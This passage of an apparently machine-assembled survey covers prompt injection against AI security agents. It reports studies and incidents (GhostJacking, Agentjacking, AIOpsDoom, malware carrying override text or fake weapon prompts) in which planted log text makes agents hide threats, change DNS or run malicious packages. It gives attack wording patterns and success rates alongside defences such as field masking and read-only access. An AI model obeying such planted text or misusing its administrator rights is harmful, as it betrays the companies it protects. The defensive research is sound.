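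| Planted text | Label | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0%, then 0% | 7%, then 0% | 9%, then 1% |
| Claim of authority | 68%, then 33% | 49%, then 24% | 34%, then 20% |
| Forged structure | 17%, then 16% | 96%, then 38% | 39%, then 10% |
| Obfuscated text | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

Direct overrides, the best-known kind of prompt injection, never changed a label, but claims of authority changed the label for 68% of the malicious logs. The evidence of the attack was still in the model's input, but a note claiming to come from an administrator changed how much weight the model gave it. A human analyst would notice that the note was in a field that a stranger had filled in.

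Tagging the fields to tell the model this cut the rate from 68% to 15%. The more elaborate defences did worse on this attack, with rates of 22% for the filter and 33% for fixed output. Pandey and Bhujang's explanation for the 33% is that fixed output acts only after the model has read the claim and leaves it no room to express doubt. They never combined the filter with fixed output, so the study does not show how well all the defences would work together.

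The obfuscated text failed in all twelve of its conditions. This is weak evidence about text that really is encoded, because the attack was in plain letters with a misleading label. The result is still a useful control. The model did not overlook these attacks on its own, so the other planted texts caused its failures.

Averaged over all the texts and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with the filter and 11.8% with fixed output. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because half of the planted texts hardly worked even without a defence and an attacker would soon stop using them. For forged structure and claims of authority alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. An attacker who knew that the model wrote summaries would choose forged structure and still succeed 38% of the time.

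*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates. Its attacks on three production models, using 2,569 poisoned entries in a set of 12,847, succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Filtering the input, strengthening the instructions and checking the output together reduced this to 8.4%. Attacks that split one instruction across several log entries succeeded 76.4% of the time. Splitting gets the instruction past any filter that examines entries one at a time, but a model that reads many entries together can reassemble it.

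### Why summaries are the weakest task

An agent labeling a log picks one of a few words, but an agent summarizing it must also decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how firmly to state the conclusion. Planted text can shift any of these decisions without producing an obviously false statement. When a log contained a forged ending followed by a verdict that the activity was harmless, GPT-4o-mini often treated that verdict as the log's own conclusion.

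The damage is also harder to spot. Pandey and Bhujang report that forged structure succeeded on 96% of undefended summaries, usually by making the summary omit the attack or play it down. It almost never produced an explicit benign label, so they conclude that a monitor searching for that label would miss nearly every case. However, the one example they print does describe the event as benign.

*The Weight of Evidence*, a poster presented by Wilson of Microsoft at DEF CON 34 in 2026, reports the same difficulty with a triage agent. Changing one attacker-controlled field could alter the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so a wrong verdict could look well reasoned. Wilson recommends watching for silent closures before noisy escalations.

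Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support any judgement that an alert is benign. Ordinary software could then look up who controls those fields. If the only support for closing an alert is a username or a browser name, the software should send the alert to a person, however convincing the model's explanation is.

### The simulated analyst that got it wrong

The same study included a simulated analyst, a program without a language model that returns verdicts at rates based on earlier publications. It costs nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, which makes it attractive for testing software. The simulator predicted that direct overrides would succeed against 92% of undefended labels, but none succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

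The program predicted a 95% success rate for forged structure in undefended summaries, close to the measured 96%, but it underestimated how well that attack would work against the defences. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was only 0.22 over the 16 conditions for labels. It was 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations.

The simulator's largest error comes from the age of its data. Early papers on prompt injection described models that readily obeyed an order to ignore their instructions, and developers have since trained models to resist such orders. Pandey and Bhujang advise using simulators to generate hypotheses, then measuring the actual model and repeating the measurement whenever the model or the prompt changes.

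### A forensic agent that collects its own evidence

GPT-4o-mini only answered questions about logs that the researchers gave it. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's talk at Black Hat Asia in 2026, describes an attack on an agent that gathers evidence itself. Nakajima, an incident responder at the Japanese company NTT Data, connected a model through MCP to Velociraptor, a tool that investigators use to collect evidence from many computers and run commands on them. In the scenario, an attacker has already broken into a Windows computer, and an analyst asks the agent to investigate it. This attacker has more access than the one in Pandey and Bhujang's study, who could only send requests from outside.

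Nakajima mostly chose models with downloadable weights, because forensic data is sensitive and investigators often work on isolated networks. The demonstrations used Qwen3-235B, released in April 2025.

When the agent looked for programs that restart themselves, it found the planted text in the settings of a scheduled task with an innocent name. When it investigated suspicious network traffic, it found the text in a web server's reply, which it read for background on the connection. Nakajima's text imitated the end of a tool result, so the model treated the words after it as something other than evidence. Those words were an order in the name of the security administrator. Many developers had assumed that the rigid data format MCP uses for tool results would protect a model against injection.

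The talk groups the outcomes under three names:

- Hide: the agent reports that it found no threat, although the malicious task is in the data it has just read.
- Mislead: the agent accuses a legitimate program, in this case the task that updates Microsoft's Edge browser, and invents reasons. The analyst may spend hours on it or end the investigation early.
- Exploit: the agent uses Velociraptor's powers on the attacker's behalf, to run commands, reach other machines or send data out.

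Nakajima measured only the "hide" outcome, with four models from 2025 and four versions of the analyst's prompt, labelled A to D. Prompt A set out two steps, named signs to look for and required an answer in an exact JSON format. The prompts became more casual from B to D, and D asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. Each combination of model and prompt ran 50 times, for a total of 800 runs.

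| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict format | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| B: concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| C: brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| D: casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The analyst's wording mattered as much as the choice of model. Qwen3-235B never hid the threat under prompt A and always hid it under B and C. The slides therefore recommend strict output and state that it cuts the attack's success rate to about 0% on all the models, but their table shows 12% for gpt-oss-120B, or six of 50 runs. That would be a serious failure rate for an agent that examines hundreds of machines a day. Even zero successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

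The strict format may also account for only part of the result. Prompt A differed from the others in its explicit steps and its list of warning signs, and either could have kept the model on its task. The planted text was also an instruction to write one particular sentence, which the JSON answer has no place for. The slides do not show how the test scored a correctly formatted answer that marked the machine as not suspicious. Pandey and Bhujang's results are another reason for caution, since 38% of the forged-structure attacks on summaries still succeeded with fixed output. But in their version the software imposed the format after the model had read the log, whereas Nakajima's analyst specified it at the start.

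Asking for a fixed format is still an easy improvement. The gain disappears if analysts can also type casual questions into the same agent, since a tired analyst is likely to write something closer to prompt D. A company can avoid this by building the detailed request into the software and letting the analyst choose only the machine and the time period.

### Why "override" text failed in one study and worked in the other

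In Pandey and Bhujang's test, a bare order to disregard earlier instructions never changed a label. Nakajima's planted text also announced an override, but it fooled Qwen3-235B nearly every time under prompts other than prompt A. That text combined the override with the two tricks that did work on GPT-4o-mini: it claimed to come from a security administrator, and it followed a forged end of the data.

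The two studies also used different models and tasks, so they cannot show on their own that the wording made the difference. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because one model read both kinds of text in the same setting. It tested agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them, with test software intercepting every command. GPT-4o, from 2024, resisted a log entry that declared a system override in all five runs, but issued the planted command in all five runs when the entry looked like a routine error message citing a company procedure. Two texts are a small sample, but the result fits the pattern in the other studies, where plausible text that resembles the operator's own working material hijacks agents more often than text that sounds like an attack.

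Commercial filters had the same weakness. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one of Shah's 32 attack texts, the one with the obvious override, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Both recognised the attacks when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. A deployer who tests an agent only with phrases such as "ignore your instructions" will therefore get a reassuring but nearly meaningless result. The test set should also include claims of authority, forged structure and imitations of the company's own procedures, each in the log format that the agent reads.

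### Newer models

In April 2026, Shah tested eight models with 160 attempts each and counted how often a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. This happened in 86.2% of attempts for Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, and 52.5% for GPT-4o. For two models from early 2026, the rate was 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A recent release date doesn't guarantee resistance, though, since Qwen3 Coder Next is also from 2026 and its rate was 33.1%.

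Noticing an attack and resisting it turned out to be different abilities. Opus 4.6 identified the planted text in 80% of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, but only Opus sometimes obeyed it. These figures concern planted commands, so they do not show whether a model that refuses a command would also keep a planted excuse out of its summary.

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) provides the most recent evidence on verdicts. It examines a common arrangement in which a fast, cheap model screens every web request and passes the suspicious ones to a slower examiner. Two of the fast models were Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026, and Clef, which Cloudflare released in October. Both return a probability instead of prose. The researchers inserted attacks into real browsing traffic and set each model's threshold so that it would escalate 5% of harmless requests.

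They then added a parameter that described the request as a routine health check. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from September 2024, escalated 23% of these attacks, down from 88%. Jev stayed at 99%, and Clef went from 98% to 99%. An explicit instruction to the model backfired on the two newer models, Jev and Clef, which escalated at least 99% of even the harmless requests that contained one.

Attacks succeeded more often when the researchers used a program that kept altering a request and reading the model's probability, as any customer of a hosted model can. Within 300 queries, the program got 43% of the attacks past Jev. Jev's answers to the same request vary, and when the researchers submitted the successful requests again, it escalated them in 60% of its answers. The program got 26% of attacks past Clef within 150 queries, and all of those requests worked again because Clef always answers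 the same request in the same way. Every attack that Qwen2.5-7B had originally caught got past it, after a median of seven queries.

Few SOCs could examine 5% of harmless traffic. At a limit of 1%, the search got 71% of the attacks below Jev's threshold. Requests that evade one model seldom evade another, so an attacker has to know or guess which model the company uses. This is a modest reason for the company not to disclose it.

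An attacker may also prefer to cause too many alerts rather than none. Adding about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to harmless requests made Clef escalate 97% of them. An analyst, or a slower and more expensive agent, then has to review these false alerts while the alert for the real attack is still in the same queue.

Laboratory tests leave out most of the path between the attacker and the model. A SIEM may cut long fields short, rename them or change their characters, which may or may not break planted text. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, another DEF CON 34 poster, describes a test that follows planted text through a production SIEM to see which fields survive and which agents they influence. The poster's abstract gives no success rates. A company can run a simple version by sending a harmless marked sentence to its own web server and checking what the agent receives.

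### Attackers who already write for the machine

Malware authors have started to include text aimed at AI tools, a set of techniques that Cisco's Fetterman (2026) calls "AI-analysis evasion" in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*. An early example appeared in June 2025, when somebody in the Netherlands uploaded a half-finished program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service. Its code contained a paragraph telling any AI reader to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research (*In the Wild*, 2025) tested the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both from April 2025, and both continued the analysis. The paragraph was a plain override, the kind that later failed in Pandey and Bhujang's test.

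Since then attackers have found that making the model stop may be enough, without deceiving it. In June 2026 SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, described a Mac backdoor that it linked to North Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* explains that the program carried 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, memory errors and repeated failures. These imitated the internal messages of an AI triage tool, apparently to make an agent give up.

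Another method exploits the models' safety training. The security company ESET found a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that attacks Ukrainian targets, with a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), ESET believes the group wanted the comment to make an AI system stop reading before it reached the malicious code. The Russian magazine Хакер (2026) reports that Python packages from a series of attacks in June 2026 contained fake instructions for biological and nuclear weapons for the same purpose. Models had also refused to help Hugging Face's responders because their logs contained real attack commands (section 2), but in these newer cases the attackers added the text to cause a refusal.

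ITmedia's Japanese account of ESET's findings, *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), describes two more variants. Some packages contained text instructing the model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. Another repeated one short phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's input before it reached the relevant code. ESET advises treating a missing answer as a reason for further checks.

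In March 2026, Cloudflare researchers found such text in scripts that customers had uploaded to the company's network. It was meant to persuade Cloudflare's detection systems that the scripts were harmless. The researchers then added similar comments to 100 scripts that they knew to be malicious or abusive. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports 18,400 calls to seven models. The most vulnerable, one of the cheaper models, detected 90% of the scripts without the comments and 67% with as few as 20 of them. Very large numbers of comments made some models more likely to flag the scripts again. Detection across all the models dropped to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of the file, but part of that drop may come from file size. Comments make up such a small share mainly in large files, and the models caught only 12 to 18% of files above 3 megabytes,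 whatever the comments said.

Organised criminals have also used the method in real intrusions. In March 2026 Mandiant responded to several supply-chain compromises in which a group called UNC6780 or TeamPCP tampered with software that other companies install. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, which covers Mandiant's latest report on AI risk, lists prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models among the group's techniques.

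In these cases the planted text was in scripts, packages and programs, while the laboratory studies used web or sign-in logs. Text in a script can also reach logs, because EDR software records the commands that run on a computer, including any comments in them. Nakajima's slides cite a demonstration by the security company Sygnia in which comments inside a command in PowerShell, a Windows scripting language, caused an AI-generated summary to leave out the malicious activity.

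These cases show that attackers are trying, but they are poor evidence of how often the attempts succeed, because researchers find the failed and clumsy ones most easily. A successful attempt against a SOC agent may leave only an alert that the agent closed with a sensible explanation, which nobody has a reason to reopen.

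## How text planted in logs makes the agent misuse its administrator rights

An agent with administrator rights can do harm directly, while one that can only search logs and write reports does harm through the people who rely on it. At Stryker, the attackers had to take over an Intune administrator's account before they could wipe anything. Text planted in a log may lead an agent to send the same kind of command without the attacker having to take over an account.

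### How planted text reaches the management plane

A security agent reads some text written by outsiders, and it holds credentials for the consoles that control the company's defences. An outsider who can only choose a username or a browser name can therefore influence the commands the agent sends to the firewall or the user directory.

Suppose the file downloaded to ACC-PC-14 has a long name that reads like a note from the EDR vendor and presents an exemption from scanning as the usual fix for this alert. The agent orders the exemption through the EDR console. The console confirms that the agent's token is valid and that its role allows it to set exemptions, then applies the setting. The audit log records a policy change by the SOC's own agent during an open incident, when analysts expect policy changes. Access control checks whether the agent may give this order, but it has no information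 about the outsider's file name that prompted it.

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup that sells protection against hijacked agents, calls such a sequence an "Authorized Intent Chain". Hackread's *Agentjacking* quotes Tenet as saying that security tools look for unauthorised behaviour and that this kind of attack contains none.

### What changes when an agent replaces a playbook

Attackers could misuse automated response long before companies added language models to it. If a playbook disables any account after ten failed sign-ins, a stranger who knows the staff's usernames can lock them all out by typing wrong passwords. If a playbook blocks every address that sends attack traffic, an intruder inside a supplier's network can launch attacks from it and get the supplier blocked.

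Planting text in logs is an old technique that security engineers call log injection. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that it traditionally meant damaging the log's format, for example by forging entries or cutting real ones short to hide an intrusion. Strict formatting prevents most of these attacks, but it doesn't stop an attacker from putting an ordinary sentence in an ordinary field, which is all they need when a language model reads the log.

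In the lockout example, the attacker chooses when the playbook runs and whom it affects, but can only trigger the action its author chose. If a SOC's 20 playbooks use six kinds of action, an attacker who triggers them can cause six kinds of disruption. The engineers can review all six in advance and exempt the accounts and servers that must stay available. Unless somebody writes a similar list for an agent, planted text can push it towards anything its credentials allow, including combinations of actions that nobody considered.

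A company may give the agent the service account that its SOAR software already uses. That account may have had broad rights for years without much trouble, because the playbooks used only a few of them and text in an alert could not trigger the rest. The account becomes more dangerous when an agent holds it, even with the same permissions, because planted text could lead the agent to use any of them.

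An agent can be safer than a playbook in some respects. A playbook will lock out forty employees in a minute without pausing, while an agent might notice the pattern and ask an analyst. An attacker can also trigger a playbook every time, whereas text planted for an agent works only some of the time. The risk an agent adds therefore depends on how often planted text succeeds as well as on what the agent is allowed to do.

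### GhostJacking: a blocked request that changed the DNS

Tenet demonstrated an attack called GhostJacking at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August 2026. One version involved Cloudflare, which many companies use to filter web traffic and to run their DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.com into a network address. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, the agent had one MCP connection for reading Cloudflare's records and another that could make changes through Cloudflare's programming interface.

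An attacker sends a web request that the firewall will block. The request's browser-name field contains text that imitates a security scanner's output and reports a problem with the company's DNS. The firewall blocks the request and logs it word for word. Later, an analyst asks the agent to review the blocked events. The agent reads the false finding, uses its administrator rights to change the DNS records as the finding recommends, and reports the issue as resolved. The company's web and email traffic can now go to the attacker, who can use password-reset emails to take over many other accounts.

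The firewall correctly blocked the request before it reached the company's web server, but doing so created the log entry that the agent read. Logging the request word for word was also reasonable, since an investigator needs to see exactly what an attacker sent. The danger came from giving an agent that reviews blocked requests the right to change DNS, which that task does not require.

SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet's result against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as nine successes in ten attempts. SC Media identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. Ten attempts leave a good deal of uncertainty. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the success rate p at which nine or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

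10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 55%.

The upper end is the rate at which nine or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 99.7%.

Even a 55% failure rate would be intolerable for an account that controls a company's domain. But the interval accounts only for chance in ten runs, not for differences between Tenet's setup and another company's. One difference that could matter a great deal is whether Claude Code had to ask a person before making the change, and neither SecurityWeek nor SC Media reports whether Tenet required this. If Tenet did not, the nine successes were against an agent that already had permission to act alone.

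The result seems even stranger given Shah's tests, in which the same model issued none of the planted commands. Several differences could explain the gap. Shah used a fixed set of texts, counted only commands that matched the planted one word for word, and asked the agent to run commands on a server instead of changing a setting through an approved tool. A DNS change through Cloudflare's own interface may look much more like routine administration to the model than an unfamiliar command does.

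An attacker can also improve the text by trial and error. In an experiment by Tenet, one AI session wrote attacks for another, with which it shared no memory, and used each refusal to work out what wording the target would accept, until an attack succeeded. A real attacker would not see the refusals of a company's own agent, but could buy the same product and test attacks on a private copy. SecurityWeek does not connect this experiment to the nine successes. The experiment still suggests that a test with a fixed list of texts, like Shah's, gives a lower bound on what a patient attacker could achieve.

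### The Datadog and Sentry versions

Tenet repeated the attack on two other services. Datadog collects logs and performance data from a company's systems, and Sentry collects error reports from its software. Both let a web page send records using a key contained in the page, so any visitor can find the key and send their own records.

| Service | Who can plant text | What the agent did | Reported result |
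|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Anyone whose request the firewall blocks | Changed the DNS and reported the issue as resolved | 9 of 10 with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Datadog | Anyone with a published key; Tenet found more than 2,700 | Ran the attacker's command, which exposed cloud credentials | Shown with Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6, without a success rate |
| Sentry | Anyone with a published key; Tenet found nearly 2,400 | Ran a malicious package after Sentry's own agent had endorsed it | Shown with Cursor, without a success rate |

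In the Datadog version, the planted record was a false urgent alert that included a diagnostic step. When an engineer asked the agent to check for errors, the agent ran the step.

The Sentry version is the most instructive for a SOC that uses several agents. Sentry has its own agent, Seer, which analyses errors. When the coding agent Cursor queried Sentry about the planted error, Seer read the false report and returned the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then ran the malicious package. Cursor received the advice as analysis from a trusted service, so labelling the original report as untrusted would have helped only if Seer had passed the label on.

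Security companies often propose a second agent to check the first. This can catch ordinary mistakes, which was the purpose of the reviewing agent in AIDA, but it protects less against planted text. If both agents base their conclusions on the same log entry, their agreement is no more reliable than that entry. Checking who controls the fields behind each claim, as Pandey and Bhujang suggest, would also help.

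Tenet Security had described a simpler version of the Sentry attack, called Agentjacking, two months earlier, in June 2026. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) explains that the false error report contained a "resolution" formatted like Sentry's own guidance. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with open errors, the agent ran the command in the resolution with the developer's rights, so the attacker could reach the developer's cloud keys and code-repository credentials.

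Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, while Forkast reports that rate for Claude Code alone. Infosecurity Magazine adds that agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. This does not contradict Pandey and Bhujang's study, in which the tags helped protect a model that only had to label logs. But a general warning in the prompt is clearly a weak basis for giving an agent write access.

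Tenet also tested agentjacking outside the laboratory, and reported that agents at more than 100 organisations, including a company worth about $250 billion, ran its harmless test package. This is good evidence that real companies had connected their agents in the vulnerable way. The success rate cannot be calculated from the coverage in Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine, which does not report how many organisations received a false error report without their agents acting on it.

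### How much to discount a seller's evidence

Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so its broader claims need more scrutiny than its demonstrations. Its estimates of how many companies are exposed vary most. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare connection, including six confirmed members of the Fortune 500. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens with the claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. The same article says that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, but a company using either product is exposed to GhostJacking only if someone has also connected an agent that reads the product's records and can make changes.

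Tenet also overstates how invisible the attack is. The title of its June post claims that nothing catches it, and the post concludes that monitoring the running agent is the only remaining defense. Yet Tenet's own free tool for Cursor and Claude Code, agent-jackstop, relies mainly on an ordinary control. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the tool blocks outgoing network connections unless somebody has approved the destination. That stops the agent from fetching the malicious package or sending out stolen credentials.

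The same block would probably not stop the DNS change, because an agent that manages Cloudflare must be able to reach Cloudflare. But a company that raises an alert whenever a DNS record changes would learn of it quickly, even though the agent was authorised to make the change. Tenet's tests support a narrower claim, that checks on identity and permission will not stop a hijacked agent, and checks for known malware will not either if it uses only legitimate tools.

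Tenet told Sentry about Agentjacking on 3 June 2026 and reported the later findings to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry the same month. By 12 June Sentry had added a filter that blocked the particular text Tenet had used. Callahan reports that Sentry declined to change the platform itself and called such a change "technically not defensible". SC Media reports Tenet's statement that the three companies accept they cannot close the gap at their end, but includes no comment from the companies.

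Their position is technically plausible. An error tracker has to accept reports from strangers' browsers, where many errors happen, and it cannot reliably distinguish a false report from a real one. A vendor can, however, fix a flaw in its own product. Tenet also found that a planted document could be used to send data out of Anthropic's Claude Desktop past its network restrictions, and Anthropic fixed this before the talk. Preventing GhostJacking is mostly up to whoever connects the agent. The advisers quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommend giving agents that process logs and alerts read-only access.

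### AIOpsDoom: a false diagnosis with a harmful fix

Pasquini and colleagues tested the same weakness on a larger scale and published the details at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They studied AIOps (AI for IT operations), in which agents diagnose faults in a company's software and propose or apply repairs. Much like a SOC agent, these agents start when an alert arrives, search logs and other telemetry over several rounds, and finish with an action.

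The attacker in the experiment knew nothing about the inside of the target system and could only use its public interface. An automated tool, AIOpsDoom, first explored the application as an ordinary visitor would and listed the places that accepted input. It then sent requests designed to fail, with planted text in the fields it could change. Applications usually log failed requests in detail so that engineers can investigate them, which makes errors a reliable way to get text into the logs. The errors also let the attacker start the agent, because more than 100 in a minute triggered an alert that launched it.

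The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors, followed by a fix. In one example, the false cause of a flood of "page not found" errors was an outdated web server, and the fix was an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controlled. The attacker had actually caused the errors by requesting pages that did not exist. GPT-4o adopted both the false cause and the fix.

The experiment tested two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Flash, which adds workflow supervision and lessons from past failures. Each ran on both GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The targets were three demonstration applications, and the attacker tried to make the agent apply one of three harmful fixes: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with a known vulnerability, or weakening a security setting. Each of the 36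 resulting configurations ran five times, for 180 trials, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them on average.

| What varied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet 97%, AstronomyShop 92%, HotelReservation 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Attacker's fix | Downgrade 93%, malicious source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent's final remedy matched the one the attacker wanted, whether or not the company's systems carried it out. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, made the comparison, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 of its judgements by hand. Where a person applies the agent's recommendations, a harmful recommendation would have reached that person in 90% of runs.

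That person might not notice, because agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. One such detail was the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned and an outsider might not know. An engineer who checked it would find it correct and might trust the rest.

The alert was convenient for the attacker but not essential. In a further test, the agent inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs against Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination that had been hardest to attack.

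### Why the diagnosis worked and the commands failed

To test whether the wording mattered, Pasquini and colleagues kept the delivery method and the harmful fix but replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard injection texts collected from public sources. They used the configuration that had been easiest to attack, SocialNet with ReAct and GPT-4o, and switched off the optional external safeguards. They tried each text three times, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 53.6% of the attempts, the agent identified the text as malicious and usually proposed countermeasures. In 42.9%, it ignored the text and diagnosed the errors some other way, and in the remaining 3.6%, it ran out of rounds.

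A false diagnosis planted in a log can mislead an agent because it fits the agent's task, which is to find a cause and a remedy. The log appears to contain both, and accepting them ends the investigation sooner than looking further. An order to disregard earlier instructions, by contrast, conflicts with the task, and developers train models to resist it. Pasquini and colleagues call the use of false diagnoses "adversarial reward-hacking". In reward hacking, a system finds a shortcut that satisfies the measure of its task without doing the task properly. Here the attacker plants the shortcut in the log.

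The attacker also causes the errors, so the false diagnosis can describe errors that really are in the logs. An agent that simply checks for those errors will find them and become more likely to accept the false diagnosis.

Prompt-injection filters had the same difficulty. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, a research detector, flagged 15%. The text looked like bad advice about servers, which real logs and tickets also contain, and nothing in it looked like an attempt to take over a model.

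The difference between zero and 90% is weaker evidence than it appears. Several of the ten standard texts came from attempts to fool chatbots, such as requests written as fiction, and would look absurd in a server log. Zero successes in about 30 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 10%. A carefully written order in the right format might do better, as Nakajima's forged tool result did on the forensic agent. Still, the result fits the pattern in Shah's tests.

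### Why HotelReservation was harder to attack

The attacker had the least room to plant text in HotelReservation, because its logs recorded nothing that an outsider could choose. The attacker could use only traces, which are records that follow a request through the application, and these stored just the web address of each request. In web addresses, codes replace spaces and many punctuation marks, so the planted sentences were badly garbled and the agent ignored them more often.

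Even so, the attack succeeded 82% of the time, although the paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 failed runs for HotelReservation, which would make the rate about 78% of its 60 trials. A SIEM that changes characters or stores only web addresses may therefore reduce the risk a little, but a company should not count on it as a defence, because models read text quite well even when its spaces are replaced.

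AstronomyShop happened to protect its agent in a different way. It produced much more telemetry that no outsider could influence, so the agent was less likely to open a planted record during its search. An attacker can partly offset this by causing more errors, which adds planted records and directs the agent's search towards them.

### From test systems to a working SOC

Pasquini and colleagues tested three demonstration applications with no real users, no changes made by other engineers, and nobody defending them against this attack. They also used older models. The attack succeeded less often on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o, and the researchers suggest that more capable models are better at noticing that a username has no reason to contain repair advice. A leading model from late 2026 would probably fall for the same texts less often than the 90% average. It could still be vulnerable to other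 attacks, since Sonnet 4.6 resisted every one of Shah's planted commands but failed nine times in ten against Tenet.

A low rate may also be too high for an agent with administrator rights, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that is hijacked in 1.5% of attempts would still have about a 9% chance of resisting all 160 of Shah's attempts on it. An attacker who made 50 attempts at that rate would have a 53% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, a model that resists a text once will usually resist it again, but the attacker can vary the text. Defenders are less likely than usual to notice 50 failed attacks here, because the failures are blocked requests and application errors, which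 arrive in large numbers every day and which the attacker wants the agent to look at.

No one in these experiments attacked a commercial SOC product. Tenet hijacked coding agents that engineers had connected to security and monitoring services. Pasquini and colleagues hijacked agents that repair software, and they expect their attack to work on AI-run SOCs, which read similar data with similar tools, but leave that test to later research. Nakajima came closer by using a hijacked forensic agent to run commands through Velociraptor, but did not measure how often this worked. Seymour writes that text planted in a SOC's telemetry can let an attacker direct tool calls, suppress detections and send investigations after decoys.

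A SOC product might resist planted text better than the agents in these tests. In Cloudflare's alert-analysis service (Cloudflare, 2026), ordinary software collects the evidence, a team of specialised agents analyses it, and human analysts receive the agents' recommendations. Planted text could still distort a recommendation, but a person would have to act on it before a customer's systems changed.

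A SOC agent may be easier to hijack than a coding agent because it reads strangers' text all day, while a coding agent does so only occasionally, when it looks up an error. The entries a SOC agent examines most closely are also the ones an attacker is most likely to have written. It may also hold rights over every laptop and account in the company, while a coding agent usually has only those of one developer. A buyer can learn a lot about a product's exposure by asking the vendor whether the agent session that reads raw log text can also call tools that change something, and which ones.

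## Finding and masking the data attackers control

Masking means having ordinary software replace outsiders' text before the agent reads a log. Text that never reaches the model cannot hijack it, so masking works equally well for old and new models. But a company has to know which fields outsiders can write to, and product documentation is a poor guide. In LevelBlue's test (section 3), the Windows username field exceeded its documented limit, and so did the domain field beside it, which kept 120 characters.

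### Sending a marker through every entry point

The most reliable way to find attacker-controlled fields is to write text to them and see where it turns up. The method comes from taint analysis, which software engineers use to follow untrusted input through a program.

1. List every source the agent can read: the SIEM, the EDR console, the ticketing system, and anything it looks up during an investigation, such as web pages or malware databases.
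2. For each source, list the ways somebody without an account could add text to it.
3. Send a unique, harmless marker through each one, for example "kestrel-0417" as the browser name and "kestrel-0418" in the web address. Separate numbers show which entry point each record came from.
4. Include requests that fail as well as ones that succeed.
5. Search everything the agent can read for the markers, including lower-case, web-encoded and Base64 versions.
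6. Label every field that contains a marker as attacker-controlled, and note how much text it kept.
7. Repeat the test after connecting a new source or upgrading a product.

The marker should never contain an instruction, since a live agent might follow it. The search should also cover what the agent's own tools return, as in Seymour's test, because the SIEM may have altered a field on the way.

One request per page is too few to find the fields attackers control. When Pasquini and colleagues attacked three demonstration applications, 100 requests produced on average about 75 records containing planted text in SocialNet, 22 in HotelReservation and 5.5 in AstronomyShop. The attack still usually succeeded on AstronomyShop, so a field that rarely captures outsiders' text needs a label too.

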